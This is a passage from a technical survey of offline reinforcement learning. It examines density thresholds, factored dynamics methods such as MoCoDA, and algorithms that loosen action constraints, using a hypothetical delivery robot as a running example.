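There is also a problem with density thresholds that has nothing to do with models of the dynamics. For continuous quantities, density means probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on the units and on how they stretch. If z = f(x) is an invertible recoding of a single variable x, then

density of z = (density of x) / |f′(x)|.

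Suppose the logs give a density of 0.2 for a speed of 0.25 meters per second and 0.8 for a speed of 2. If the robot needs a density of at least 0.3, it may travel only at the higher speed. Now suppose an engineer uses the square of the speed instead, which is proportional to braking distance on level ground. This change divides each density by twice the speed, giving 0.4 for the slow speed and 0.2 for the fast one. The same threshold now permits only the slow speed, although the robot, the town and the logs are unchanged.

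Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that recoding data can change its densities almost without limit. Given any continuous density that is positive throughout a convex region, and target densities that vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum, some invertible recoding gives every point its target density. They assume a perfect density model, so better estimation cannot remove this dependence on the coding. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. White and black have the same density because the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much of the color space. A rule that flags low-density colors flags a particular dark gray but not white.

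The proof shows only that recoding can alter densities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose input features to confuse a density model, though cameras and image processing can alter densities unintentionally. When states are discrete, recoding does not change their probabilities, but someone still has to decide which situations count as the same state.

Only some of the rules in the dispute have this weakness. Recoding leaves density ratios unchanged because the factor |f′(x)| cancels. A smooth recoding also preserves a limit on support, since a region with zero density keeps zero density. But it can change which states pass a plain density threshold and which moves a Lyapunov density model permits. The proof of Kang and colleagues holds in any coordinates, but the protected set depends on which coordinates are used. A defender of density thresholds therefore has to argue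 for particular coordinates, presumably ones in which nearby states behave alike, and that is already a claim about the dynamics.

### Assuming that the model class contains the truth

The favorable results all assume that the truth is in the model class, the set of functions that training can choose from. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under this assumption, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting is the best possible method up to a constant factor, even if the new inputs are distributed quite differently from the training inputs and the density ratio has no upper limit. In a linear regression with ten inputs, moving the average input by three standard deviations raises the expected excess error by a factor of only 1.9, given enough data.

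Ge and colleagues argue that the assumption is increasingly realistic because large modern models are flexible enough to make it approximately true. But that may not be enough. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that when the class is slightly wrong, least squares can multiply the squared error by the density ratio, even with infinite data. Suppose the best available predictor of some quantity is off by 0.005 everywhere, while a rival is exactly right except on wet ramps, where it is off by about 0.46. Wet ramps are so rare that the two have nearly the same average squared error on the data, and a tiny difference elsewhere can lead least squares to choose the rival.

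The proposed remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares two predictors only on data points where their predictions differ substantially. The rival's small advantage on ordinary streets is then ignored, and the rival loses on the wet ramps. With enough data, the error no longer depends on the density ratio. The method still needs some data from the rare region, and the effective sample for wet ramps is about 12. It could not help with the bump at x = 5. It also assumes that some predictor in the class is nearly right everywhere.

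Using a bigger class makes that assumption safer, but it can also make confident predictions impossible. Uehara and Sun's C† is a maximum over all the candidates, so adding candidates can raise it but never lower it. In the earlier example, the data allow a confident prediction at x = 5 if the class contains only lines, but not if it also contains parabolas. If the class is flexible enough to treat every state separately, C† equals the density ratio, and the defenders of density are right. The objection therefore requires a class that contains the truth and is small enough for data from common states to inform predictions in rare ones. *Engression* (2023) describes the theory of nonlinear extrapolation as quite limited, and the earlier methods it discusses assume, for example, that the function is linear beyond the data or that the effects of the inputs add up. Factored dynamics are another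 such assumption, and we can only find out whether a trained network uses them by measuring it.

The 12 moments on wet ramps are too few for the robot to learn much about wet ramps directly, but they can test the assumption that the effects of rain and slope simply add. They could refute this assumption but not confirm it, because their average has a standard error of about 0.29 noise standard deviations, which is small enough to reveal a large extra slip but not a small one. This standard error assumes that the 12 measurements are independent. If they all came from one trip up a concrete ramp, they would provide no information about a steel one.

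## Predicting new combinations from known parts

Suppose that rain, a low battery, a weak radio signal, a nearby dog and a broken streetlight each occur in 5% of the delivery robot's 100,000 recorded moments, or 5,000 times. If these conditions are independent, any given pair occurs together about 250 times and any given three about 12 times. The expected count for all five together is 100,000 × 0.05⁵, or about 0.03. The operators would have to record about three million moments to expect a single case.

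The robot may still have all the data it needs. Rain lengthens the braking distance, the low battery limits the remaining range, the weak signal delays messages, the dog moves on its own, and the broken streetlight darkens the camera image. If each condition affects a different part of what happens next, a model can learn each part from about 5,000 examples and combine the predictions.

With more conditions, most moments involve a rare combination. If there were 50 independent conditions of this kind, two or three would hold at a typical moment. A rule that permitted only combinations found in at least one in a thousand moments would allow only moments with no conditions or exactly one. Those make up 28% of the record, so the rule would forbid 72% of the operators' everyday work.

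### Factored dynamics and parent sets

Dynamics are factored if the probability of the next state splits into a product:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | Pa₁) × P₂(s′₂ | Pa₂) × … × P_k(s′_k | Pa_k)

Here s′ᵢ is one part of the next state, and its parent set, Paᵢ, consists of the parts of the present state and action that influence it. The parents of the battery's next charge, for example, might be its present charge and the motor command. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) calls each of these rules, together with its parents, a causal mechanism. A low charge at full throttle is one configuration of the battery's parents, and every recorded moment with that configuration helps to train the battery's mechanism, regardless of unrelated parts of the state such as the weather or what the dog was doing.

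The wet ramp is harder because slope and rain both affect wheel slip. They belong to the same parent set, so the model still needs an assumption about how they combine, such as that their effects add up. Dividing the mechanism further can also help. If the state includes the friction coefficient, rain determines friction, while friction and slope determine slip. Loose gravel on dry ramps may already have given the model examples of low friction on a slope.

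Few real systems are factored everywhere, because most things can affect each other at some point. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) gives the example of a robot with two arms. The arms can touch, so a single graph of influences for all situations has to link them, even though they usually don't affect each other. Dynamics are locally factored if the space of states and actions divides into neighborhoods that each have their own parent sets. In the neighborhood where the arms are far apart, there are no links between them. A function called a mask returns the links that are active for a given state and action.

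### How much data a factored model needs

MoCoDA's Theorem 1 concerns worlds with finitely many states and actions, and a model that estimates each mechanism by counting. Let k be the number of mechanisms, v the number of values each part can take, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and C a constant. Suppose the data contain at least

n ≥ C k² v log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

samples of every configuration of every parent set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by a total of at most ε. This holds for every state-action pair, including pairs that never occur in the data.

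The proof has three steps:

1. With n samples of one parent configuration, the estimated probabilities for one part are off by at most about √(v log(1/δ) / n).
2. The errors of the k parts can add up, so each part has to be accurate to within ε/k. This is the source of the k² in the theorem.
3. Extending the result to all state-action pairs at once only puts their number inside the logarithm.

None of these steps requires a sample of the whole state. Corollary 1 converts n into a total number of samples, N, for a world with m neighborhoods:

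N ≥ C m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k) log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

The corresponding bound for an unfactored model is

N ≥ C |S|²|A| log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

In a world with one neighborhood, ten parts that each have ten values, and an action of ten on/off switches, the factor |S|²|A| in the unfactored bound is about 10²³. The corresponding factor in the factored bound, k² (|S|²|A|)^(1/k), is 20,000. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the factored model needs about 66 million samples. This world has about ten trillion state-action pairs, so more than 99.999% of them would be missing from the data, but the theorem would still cover them all.

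The proof still needs dense data, but the relevant density is that of each parent set. The corollary assumes that the data are spread evenly over the parent configurations, which is rarely true of records of real behavior. If a condition holds in only 5% of moments, the robot needs about 20n moments to see it n times, compared with 2n under an even split. If a configuration never occurs in the data, the theorem gives no guarantee for any state that contains it.

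An agent can also apply pessimism to each part separately. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) puts a margin of error around the estimated probabilities for each part, then finds a policy with a guaranteed minimum performance if the true probabilities fall within those margins. The method requires knowing in advance which parts depend on which.

The gain can disappear in a world with many neighborhoods. Each of k parts can have any of 2^k parent sets, so there are (2^k)^k possible graphs, or about 10³⁰ for ten parts. Pitis and colleagues count only k·2^k, or about 10,000 for ten parts, and conclude that the gain remains exponential. With the larger count, the gain depends on few of these graphs occurring in the world, or on many neighborhoods sharing the same mechanisms.

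The factorization may also be only approximately right. If rain drains the battery slightly and the model leaves out that link, the predictions stay slightly wrong however much data the operators collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this error a floor. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the trade-off, in which ignoring weak links reduces the amount of data needed but raises the floor. In favorable cases, the amount of data needed grows only with the size of the largest component. But the paper's algorithms can request a sample of any state-action pair, whereas an offline agent has only the data collected under the behavior policy.

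### Training an agent on recombined experience

The 2020 method, CoDA, uses local factorization to recombine recorded transitions, without predicting anything. It takes two transitions in which the same parts are independent and swaps one part between them, along with that part's next state. It then applies the mask to the new combination and discards the combination if its parts would now interact, as when two billiard balls end up touching. With n transitions and m independent parts, there are up to n^m combinations, so 1,000 transitions with three parts could yield a billion. Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a simulated game of Pong, whose parts are the ball and the two paddles. An agent trained on 50,000 real transitions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Adding an equal number of recombined transitions raised this to 66.6%, slightly above the 63.0% reached with 100,000 real ones.

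Swapping a part between two transitions is valid only if the part follows the same rule in both. In one example, one of two rooms has an icy floor. Because the floor never changes within a room, it seems to have no effect on how things move. But combining a movement from the dry room with the floor of the icy one would produce false data.

CoDA can swap only parts whose parent sets do not overlap. MoCoDA removes this limit by adding a learned dynamics model:

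1. It generates new states and actions in which each parent set follows its recorded distribution, but the combinations are otherwise as varied as possible.
2. A dynamics model predicts the next state for each of them.
3. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the results, usually together with the original data.

The first test is a navigation task in a square arena. The agent's horizontal and vertical commands each affect only the matching coordinate, except in the top right quadrant, where each affects both. The data contain 20,000 transitions from left-to-right runs and 20,000 from bottom-to-top runs, which together form a right-angled route from the bottom left corner to the top right. The best route is the diagonal, which crosses an area without data.

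An unfactored network had the lowest prediction error on the recorded distribution, at 0.14 (mean squared error times 100), compared with 0.23 for a locally factored network. On the recombined states, the unfactored network's error rose to 0.95, while the factored network's rose only to 0.33. An engineer who chose between the two by their error on held-out recordings would therefore have picked the network that predicted new combinations less accurately.

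The agents then had to reach the far corner. BCQ, an offline algorithm that chooses only among actions resembling those in its training data, took an average of 58.5 steps after training on the recordings and 22.8 after training with MoCoDA. The shortcut probably explains only part of that drop. The agent can move at full speed along both axes at once, so the right-angled route should take about twice as long as the diagonal, or around 45 steps. At 58.5 steps, the original BCQ agent was following even the recorded route inefficiently. Adding model predictions for completely random states and actions also cut BCQ's average, to 31.7 steps, even though the model's errors there were about six times as large as on MoCoDA's states.

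In the harder test, HookSweep2, a simulated robot uses a long hook to sweep two boxes across a table. The million recorded transitions show an expert moving one box to one side and leaving the other near the center. The agent has to bring both boxes to the same side. This goal lies outside the support of the data, so even a constraint that only kept the agent within the support would rule it out. The success rates in the table are averages over three training runs.

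| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| MoCoDA, unfactored model | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced, unfactored model | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The rebalanced version matters because MoCoDA by itself still generates rare combinations rarely. If it drew the delivery robot's five conditions independently at their recorded rates, all five would occur together only once in about three million samples. For HookSweep2, Pitis and colleagues reweighted the generated data so that the two boxes' positions were roughly uniform. They knew the task depended on those positions, so the jump from 38.7% to 84.0% required information about the goal as well as the dynamics.

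Rebalancing gave no such gain with the unfactored dynamics model. TD3-BC reached only 26.0%, although the generated states still came from the known parent sets. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that the factored predictions themselves caused the gain, but it is indirect because the experimenters did not measure prediction error in HookSweep2 as they had in the arena. They also divided the standard deviation of the models' predictions by three to keep the generated data from straying too far.

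### Widening the constraint

Both successful agents in HookSweep2, BCQ and TD3-BC, limit actions. BCQ considers only actions drawn from a model of its training data, and TD3-BC penalizes departures from the actions in those data. Pitis and colleagues kept these limits but fitted them to the recombined data. They argue that the limits and the recombination have the same purpose, to keep the agent where its models are accurate. Recombination enlarges that region, and the limits widen to match it.

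The constraint still appears to have been useful, because SAC, an algorithm designed for agents that can keep experimenting, did worse without it. In the arena, SAC averaged 38.8 steps with MoCoDA's data, compared with 22.8 for BCQ and 21.0 for TD3-BC. In HookSweep2, it failed with every dataset. CQL, which is cautious in a different way, also failed with all of them, so the type of constraint may matter as much as having one. The experiments support the objection to confining an agent to recorded combinations, but not the stronger view that a good dynamics model makes restrictions unnecessary.

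The agent also needed the recombined data because its value function might not have generalized to new combinations by itself. Future reward depends on many steps, and parts that are separate now may interact later. Two pool balls at opposite ends of a table move independently for the next tenth of a second, but the best shot may depend on both. Even if few parts interact at each step, nearly all of them can become connected over a long horizon. Pitis and colleagues expect this to be common in complex systems, though they allow for exceptions, such as parts that never interact. An agent that plans with an accurate dynamics model avoids the problem only to the extent that it looks far enough ahead.

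Other methods may teach a policy the structure better than adding generated data does. Weltevrede and colleagues trained offline agents to control a simulated arm from four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and tested them at other angles. Rotated copies of the data can teach the agent that angle is irrelevant. The agents generalized best when the copies were used in an extra training term that made the policy respond consistently to rotated versions of a state. Ordinary offline training on the enlarged dataset, which is MoCoDA's approach, worked less well.

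### Learning which parts interact

MoCoDA supplied the structure by hand. For the arena, it hard-coded the correct mask. The true mask for HookSweep2 was unknown, so MoCoDA treated the boxes as separate whenever they were more than 5 centimeters apart and assumed that the hook always affected both. The assumption about the hook is wrong whenever it touches neither box, but the error adds unnecessary links. Leaving out a real link would be more dangerous, because the model would then confidently combine parts that interact.

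An agent in a new environment would have to learn the links between objects from data, and good predictions do not guarantee that it has found them. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer, a common type of neural network, in which each link between objects is either on or off. Training removes as many links as possible while keeping the prediction error close to that of a fully connected network. In a simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the learned sets of links differed from the true ones by an average of 1.17 links, compared with 6.29 for an ordinary transformer, although the two models' prediction errors differed by only about 7%. When they removed objects that had no influence on the outcome, the ordinary transformer's error changed by 138% on average, while SPARTAN's changed least of all the models tested.

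SPARTAN also adapted well to new combinations of changes, such as simultaneous changes to the ball and a paddle in Pong after it had trained on each separately. To do so, it needed five recorded trajectories from the new situation, which an offline agent would not have. In the two simulations, the experimenters also gave the model labels showing which pixels belonged to which object. They offer no proof that the method finds the right links.

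In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) test whether two objects interact by removing one from the model's input. If this changes the probability of what the other object did by enough, the method counts the two as interacting. But the model may be unfamiliar with scenes that lack the removed object, and a bad prediction there can be mistaken for an interaction. The method therefore alternates between retraining the dynamics model and training a separate detector of interactions. It still assumes that the state is already divided into objects, and in its main form it needs recordings in which different objects are missing.

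Some systems learn the objects as well. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that starts from video images and a pretrained vision network, then learns which objects interact at each moment. On new combinations in a simulated household benchmark, the full system succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a version that linked every object to every other. But on single tasks, without new combinations, removing the learned links lowered success by the same 18 percentage points, from 81% to 63%. The links improved performance generally, with no sign of a special benefit for new combinations. The agent also continued to learn by trial and error after the offline stage.

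Newer designs encourage models to learn relations in other ways. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects during training, so the model must infer them from the rest of the scene, and reports especially large gains on questions about what would have happened otherwise. *World-as-Graph* (2026) builds a changing graph of relations between objects and reports improvements in visual reasoning and robotic manipulation. As *World Models* points out, all such models assume that the world divides cleanly into objects. The computation needed to model every pair also grows with the square of the number of objects.

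Better training alone cannot remove the need for assumptions. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that data about some combinations of objects never determine what happens in another combination without further assumptions. In their example, a driver brakes if any signal controlling the car shows "walk" to pedestrians, with a 20% chance of doing the opposite. Under a rival rule, the driver brakes if an odd number of those signals show "walk", with the same 20% chance of doing the opposite. The two rules give the same predictions at junctions where one signal controls each car. When two signals both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the chance of braking is 80% under the first rule and 20% under the rival.

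Data from single-signal junctions cannot show which rule is right, however much of it there is, even if the model correctly specifies everything that influences the driver. This is consistent with MoCoDA's theorem, since two signals form a parent configuration that the data lack. Ejaz and Bareinboim derive conditions under which an assumed causal graph is enough to make the missing prediction. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes dynamics without interactions as the favorable case for learned world models, because the effect of each part can then often be reused independently.

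## Experiments that loosen or remove the restriction

MoCoDA kept its algorithms' limits on actions but broadened the data those limits were based on. Other researchers have loosened the limits, and a few have removed them. Most of their experiments concern which actions an agent may take rather than which states it may enter.

They are therefore indirect evidence about a density threshold on states. A looser limit on actions would let the delivery robot drive up the wet ramps that its operators avoided, and a good result would show that departing from their habits was worthwhile. But benchmark scores do not show how rare the visited states were. The gain might come entirely from common states, for example if the robot takes a familiar corner at a better steering angle. Failures are also hard to interpret, because most of these algorithms have no world model. Their failures probably come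 from bad value estimates, not from bad predictions of the next state.

### Four limits on actions

Mao and colleagues add the neighborhood constraint to the density, sample and support constraints. Suppose the best steering angle at one corner is 32 degrees, but the operators steered 20 degrees in 95 of 100 recorded passes and 30 degrees in the other five.

| Constraint | Requirement | Effect at the corner |
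|---|---|---|
| Density | The policy's action probabilities stay within a set statistical distance of the behavior policy's | The robot must still steer 20 degrees most of the time |
| Sample | The data contain the action for that state | 20 or 30 degrees |
| Support | The behavior policy's probability for the action exceeds a threshold | Any angle the operators were likely enough to use, perhaps including 32 |
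| Neighborhood | The action lies within a set distance of one recorded for that state | With a radius of 3 degrees, 17 to 23 or 27 to 33 |

The support constraint allows the whole support only if its threshold is zero. Any higher threshold excludes individual actions whose density is too low, even if they are in the support. An algorithm also has to estimate how likely the operators were to choose angles that they rarely or never used, and errors in that estimate can admit bad actions or exclude good ones. The neighborhood constraint avoids this estimate but requires choosing a radius.

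Mao and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded actions at a state, the neighborhoods cover the whole support and extend beyond it by no more than the radius. However, the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of controls. For a simulated ant with eight joints, halving the radius takes roughly 256 times as many samples. The theorem also applies to samples from a single state, and a robot with continuous sensors hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so in practice the network has to rely on data from similar states.

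Another of their results connects this limit on actions to the states an agent visits. Let r be the radius, and suppose that changing an action by one unit changes the probabilities of the next state by at most K. Then every policy that obeys the neighborhood constraint has a counterpart that obeys the sample constraint, and their distributions of visited states differ by at most γKr / (2(1 − γ)), on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, this is about 50Kr, so the bound is uninformative once Kr exceeds about 0.02. Even below that, the counterpart could itself spend much of its time in rare states, so a limit on actions does little to guarantee a high state density.

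### How much a density constraint can cost

The theoretical case that Mao and colleagues make against density constraints is their Lemma 1. Let η be a policy's expected total discounted reward, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and R_max. Suppose the total variation distance between the new policy π and the behavior policy π_β is at most √ε. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions.) Then

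η(π) ≤ η(π_β) + 2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ)².

The same cap holds if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 2ε in either direction. Mao and colleagues conclude that a poor behavior policy limits how well any policy close to it can perform, even if the data include some excellent actions.

The cap is too loose to show this in most cases. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the cap on the gain is 2,000, but no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The cap falls below 100 only if √ε is less than (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005. For that, ε must be below 0.000025, and the policy can depart from the operators' choices at most about once in 200 steps.

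The cap is high because small departures add up. At γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly the next 100 steps. A robot that departs from the operators' habits on one step in ten makes about ten departures in that time, which may be enough to reach a different part of town.

A density constraint can still ruin a policy where the lemma's cap sets no effective limit. Suppose the behavior policy in the corridor, which nearly always steps left, steps right 1% of the time. A policy within 0.1 of it can step right at most 11% of the time and will almost never reach a distant goal on the right. Lemma 1 gives no way to distinguish this case from one in which the constraint is harmless, so the argument has to rest on examples and experiments.

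### Searching near recorded actions

ANQ, the algorithm Mao and colleagues built on the neighborhood constraint, starts from each recorded action and looks for a small change that raises its estimated value. The change must stay within a radius that depends on the action's advantage, which is its estimated value minus that of the state. In their experiments, the radius is proportional to exp(−advantage), so an action with an advantage of −1 gets 2.7 times the base radius, and one with an advantage of +1 gets 0.37 times. ANQ therefore searches widely around poor actions and stays close to good ones. It learns its value estimates from the improved actions, and its final policy imitates them, with more weight on the better ones.

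The table gives average scores on D4RL tasks, where a random policy scores 0. The first two score columns each cover three simulated robots, and the last covers six datasets in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze.

| Algorithm | Constraint | Random data | Expert data | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANQ | Neighborhood | 22.4 | 106.4 | 73.6 |
| SPOT | Support | 17.1 | 105.2 | 59.9 |
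| BEAR | Support | 6.3 | 84.6 | 23.7 |
| IQL | Sample | 8.8 | 104.8 | 65.4 |
| CQL | Density | 10.2 | 100.4 | 36.3 |
| TD3-BC | Density | 7.0 | 104.9 | 20.0 |

With expert data, loosening the restriction barely improves performance, because the recorded actions are already good. With random data, ANQ scores more than twice as high as the algorithms with sample or density constraints, though its score of 22.4 is still poor.

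The type of constraint affects scores less than how it is implemented. Over all 15 locomotion datasets, SVR, a support-constrained algorithm, totaled 1,200.5, slightly ahead of ANQ's 1,194.5. BEAR, which also uses a support constraint, totaled 581.7.

In ANQ, freedom to depart from the data helped only when the value estimates could guide the agent to better actions. When Mao and colleagues replaced the search for better actions with random changes, the total score over 12 locomotion datasets fell from 875.4 to 656.7. Making no changes, which essentially turns ANQ into IQL, gave 718.8. Performance rose and then fell as the neighborhoods widened, just as the hopper's did when its density threshold loosened. In some runs with wide neighborhoods, the value estimates diverged.

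Mao and colleagues also mixed random and expert recordings in different proportions. ANQ generally did best, and its lead over CQL, IQL and SPOT grew as the expert share fell. They tuned CQL and SPOT separately for each mixture but kept ANQ's main setting fixed, so tuning probably doesn't explain the lead.

To test scarcity, they deleted random transitions from the maze data. ANQ outperformed IQL and SPOT at nearly every level of deletion, and its lead grew as the data shrank. But random deletion would cut the delivery robot's dry-ramp and wet-ramp moments by the same proportion, so wet ramps would be no rarer relative to the rest of the data. The experiment therefore shows how the algorithms cope with a small dataset, not with a rare region in a large one.

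### Limits that vary from state to state

A restriction of uniform strength may be too strict in some states and too loose in others. Nearly all human drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto highways in many ways, some of them dangerous. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, use this example to argue that an agent should copy the drivers closely at the light and choose freely among their ways of merging.

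Singh and colleagues built a small maze with the same feature. Nearly all the recorded actions in its narrow hallways lead toward the goal, while those in its wide rooms point in many directions, most of them useless. CQL and AWR, another algorithm that stays close to the data, both failed even at their best settings because they copied the aimless wandering in the rooms. With weaker constraints, they hit the walls of the hallways. No single constraint strength worked in both places. Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, reached the goal 80% of the time.

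ReDS modifies CQL, which raises the estimated values of recorded actions and lowers those of actions the new policy favors. This also props up bad actions that happen to be common in the data. ReDS trains an additional model to find those actions and lowers their values too. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the two methods subtract these amounts from an action's value in one update:

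- CQL: α [π/π_β − 1]
- ReDS: α [π/(2π_β) + g/2 − 1]

Here π and π_β are the probabilities that the new policy and the behavior policy assign to the action, α is the strength of the constraint, and g is larger for actions that the new policy rarely takes.

Suppose the operators turned right 1% of the time and left 99% of the time, while the new policy turns right 90% of the time. CQL subtracts 89α from the value of turning right and adds 0.9α to the value of turning left, which puts the right turn at a disadvantage of about 90α. With g = 1/π, ReDS subtracts about 45α from the right turn and 4α from the left, which reduces the disadvantage to about 40α. ReDS still penalizes the right turn for being rare, so it only approximates a support constraint.

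Singh and colleagues then made new datasets for the ant mazes. In the "noisy" sets, the randomness of the recorded actions varies across the maze. In the "biased" sets, the behavior policy is biased toward different actions in different regions.

| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Large, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Medium, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
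| Large, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS clearly helped with the noisy data, but not with the biased data. The experimenters designed the datasets to have the problem that ReDS addresses, and each score averages only three training runs. They measured the problem by the standard deviation, across states, of the gap between CQL's policy and the behavior policy. It was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data, but only 2 for the standard maze datasets. A uniform limit may therefore look better on standard benchmarks than it would on the records of many different drivers.

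A looser constraint was not enough by itself here either. BEAR and EDAC, two earlier methods that Singh and colleagues classify as support constraints, scored zero on all four datasets.

### Crossing small gaps in the data

Li and colleagues justify a looser limit by the shape of the data. They argue that value networks interpolate well but extrapolate poorly. Interpolation here means prediction inside the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of recorded points. In a simple test, an agent moved along a line from −10 to 10, with higher rewards nearer the right end. Value estimates learned from differently shaped datasets had low errors inside the hull or just outside it.

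They support this with a theorem about idealized, infinitely wide networks. If a new point lies at distance d from the nearest recorded point, the network's values at the two points differ by at most

C (√m √d + 2d),

where C is a constant and m is the length of the shorter of the two points when each is written as a vector. As in King and Zeng's bound, distance to the data matters and density does not. But the theorem limits how fast the *network's* value can change. The true value may change much faster, for example at a wall or where concrete gives way to painted steel.

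The hull also works poorly for judging new combinations. If rain and slope each run from 0 to 1, level dry ground is at (0, 0), a wet street at (1, 0) and a dry ramp at (0, 1). A wet ramp is at (1, 1), outside the triangle that joins the other three. Predicting it from them therefore counts as extrapolation, although a model that adds the effects of rain and slope could do it exactly. The 12 recorded moments on wet ramps would bring that corner inside the hull, however rare they are. In a maze, the hull also includes positions inside the walls, which the agent can't reach.

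The resulting algorithm, DOGE, limits actions using a network trained to predict the average distance from a proposed action to the actions recorded for that state. The policy's average distance must be no greater than that of the data. Because the average counts every recorded action, how often an action was recorded still matters. In the corridor, suppose a left step is −1, a right step is +1, and 99% of the recorded steps go left. A left step then has an average distance of 0.02 and a right step 1.98, while the average over the data is about 0.04. A policy that always stepped right would break the rule, even though right steps are in the support.

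The maze with two deleted areas, in which three leading offline methods failed, motivated DOGE. The deleted areas lie close to recorded trajectories, so a network might plausibly generalize to them. If position counts as part of the state, a density threshold on states would rule out both areas and the critical paths to the goal that run through them. The design also favors the overconservatism objection because the floor is the same inside the gaps as outside, so an agent would not be penalized for wrongly treating a gap as familiar. A fairer test would include some gaps that are safe to cross and some that are not.

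Conservative methods can also produce new behavior. COMBO, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains partly on transitions generated by a learned model and lowers its value estimates for those that differ from the data. In one test, it produced a policy that jumped after training on recordings of a half-cheetah running. Such a penalty allows an unfamiliar behavior if its predicted reward is high enough.

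### Planning for many possible worlds

NEUBAY, the algorithm in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drops pessimism. It doesn't penalize uncertainty or constrain its policy to stay near the behavior policy. Instead, it uses a posterior, a probability distribution over the world models that fit the data. In practice, the posterior is a set of 100 networks trained on the same data and treated as equally likely.

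NEUBAY scores a policy by its average performance across the models, whereas Uehara and Sun's algorithm uses the worst case. At the start of each imagined run, NEUBAY picks one model at random and keeps it until the run ends. The agent cannot see which model is in use, but it remembers everything that has happened in the run so far. It can therefore learn to try something, observe the result, and adjust, and it can do the same in the real environment.

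The simplest illustration is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that each pay out with a fixed probability. The recorded data cover only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The trained models' predictions are close together for that arm and differ about ten times as much for the other. An agent with a big enough penalty for uncertainty always pulls the familiar arm, while the Bayesian agent briefly tries the other one before committing to an arm.

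Suppose the agent has 100 pulls, spends ten on the unseen arm, and then stays with whichever arm is better.

| Unseen arm pays | Familiar arm only | Ten trials, then the better arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 50 | 9 + 81 = 90 | +40 |
| 10% of the time | 50 | 1 + 45 = 46 | −4 |

With arms this different, ten pulls would mislead the agent less than once in 500 tries. If these are the only two possibilities, the trial is worthwhile whenever the chance that the unseen arm is the good one exceeds 4/44, or about 9%. But if the recorded behavior was already good, with the familiar arm paying 90% of the time and the unseen one 50%, the trial reduces the total from 90 to 86. According to the paper, the Bayesian approach should therefore gain most when the data are poor.

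The agent still needs a sensible estimate of that chance, which the data don't provide. The networks' differing predictions about the unseen arm come from how the experimenters built and initialized the networks. If all 100 predictions happened to be low, the agent would have no reason to try the arm.

### When a bad trial cannot be survived

The loss in the bad case is only 4 because the agent can return to the familiar arm for the other 90 pulls. Suppose instead that, in the bad case, the first pull of the unseen arm destroys the robot. The total is then 0, a loss of 50. The trial is now worthwhile only if the chance that the arm is good exceeds 50/90, or about 56%.

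An agent that maximizes its average reward would accept the gamble at a 60% chance of success, because the expected total is 54 against a certain 50, but it would lose the robot 40% of the time. Averaging over models takes such a disaster into account only if some of the models predict it and the reward reflects the full harm. A single trial also has to reveal the danger early enough for the agent to respond. The delivery robot might creep onto a wet ramp and back off when its wheels begin to slip, but if the ramp ends at a busy road, the same experiment could kill someone.

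The benchmarks do not test this. A simulated robot that falls loses the rest of the episode and starts again in the next. NEUBAY is also given the exact rule that ends an episode, so it does not have to learn from data what counts as a fall. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* recommends NEUBAY for settings that allow adaptation during use, and suggests restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

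### Why NEUBAY imagines long runs

Most methods that train on imagined experience use runs of only 1 to 20 steps, to limit the buildup of model errors. An algorithm then values the start of a run by adding up the imagined rewards and an estimate for everything after the end:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q(end).

Here H is the number of steps and Q(end) is the estimated value at the last state. Sims and colleagues found that this uncorrected estimate causes failures even with perfect dynamics. An uncertainty penalty usually lowers the inflated estimates, but NEUBAY has no such penalty.

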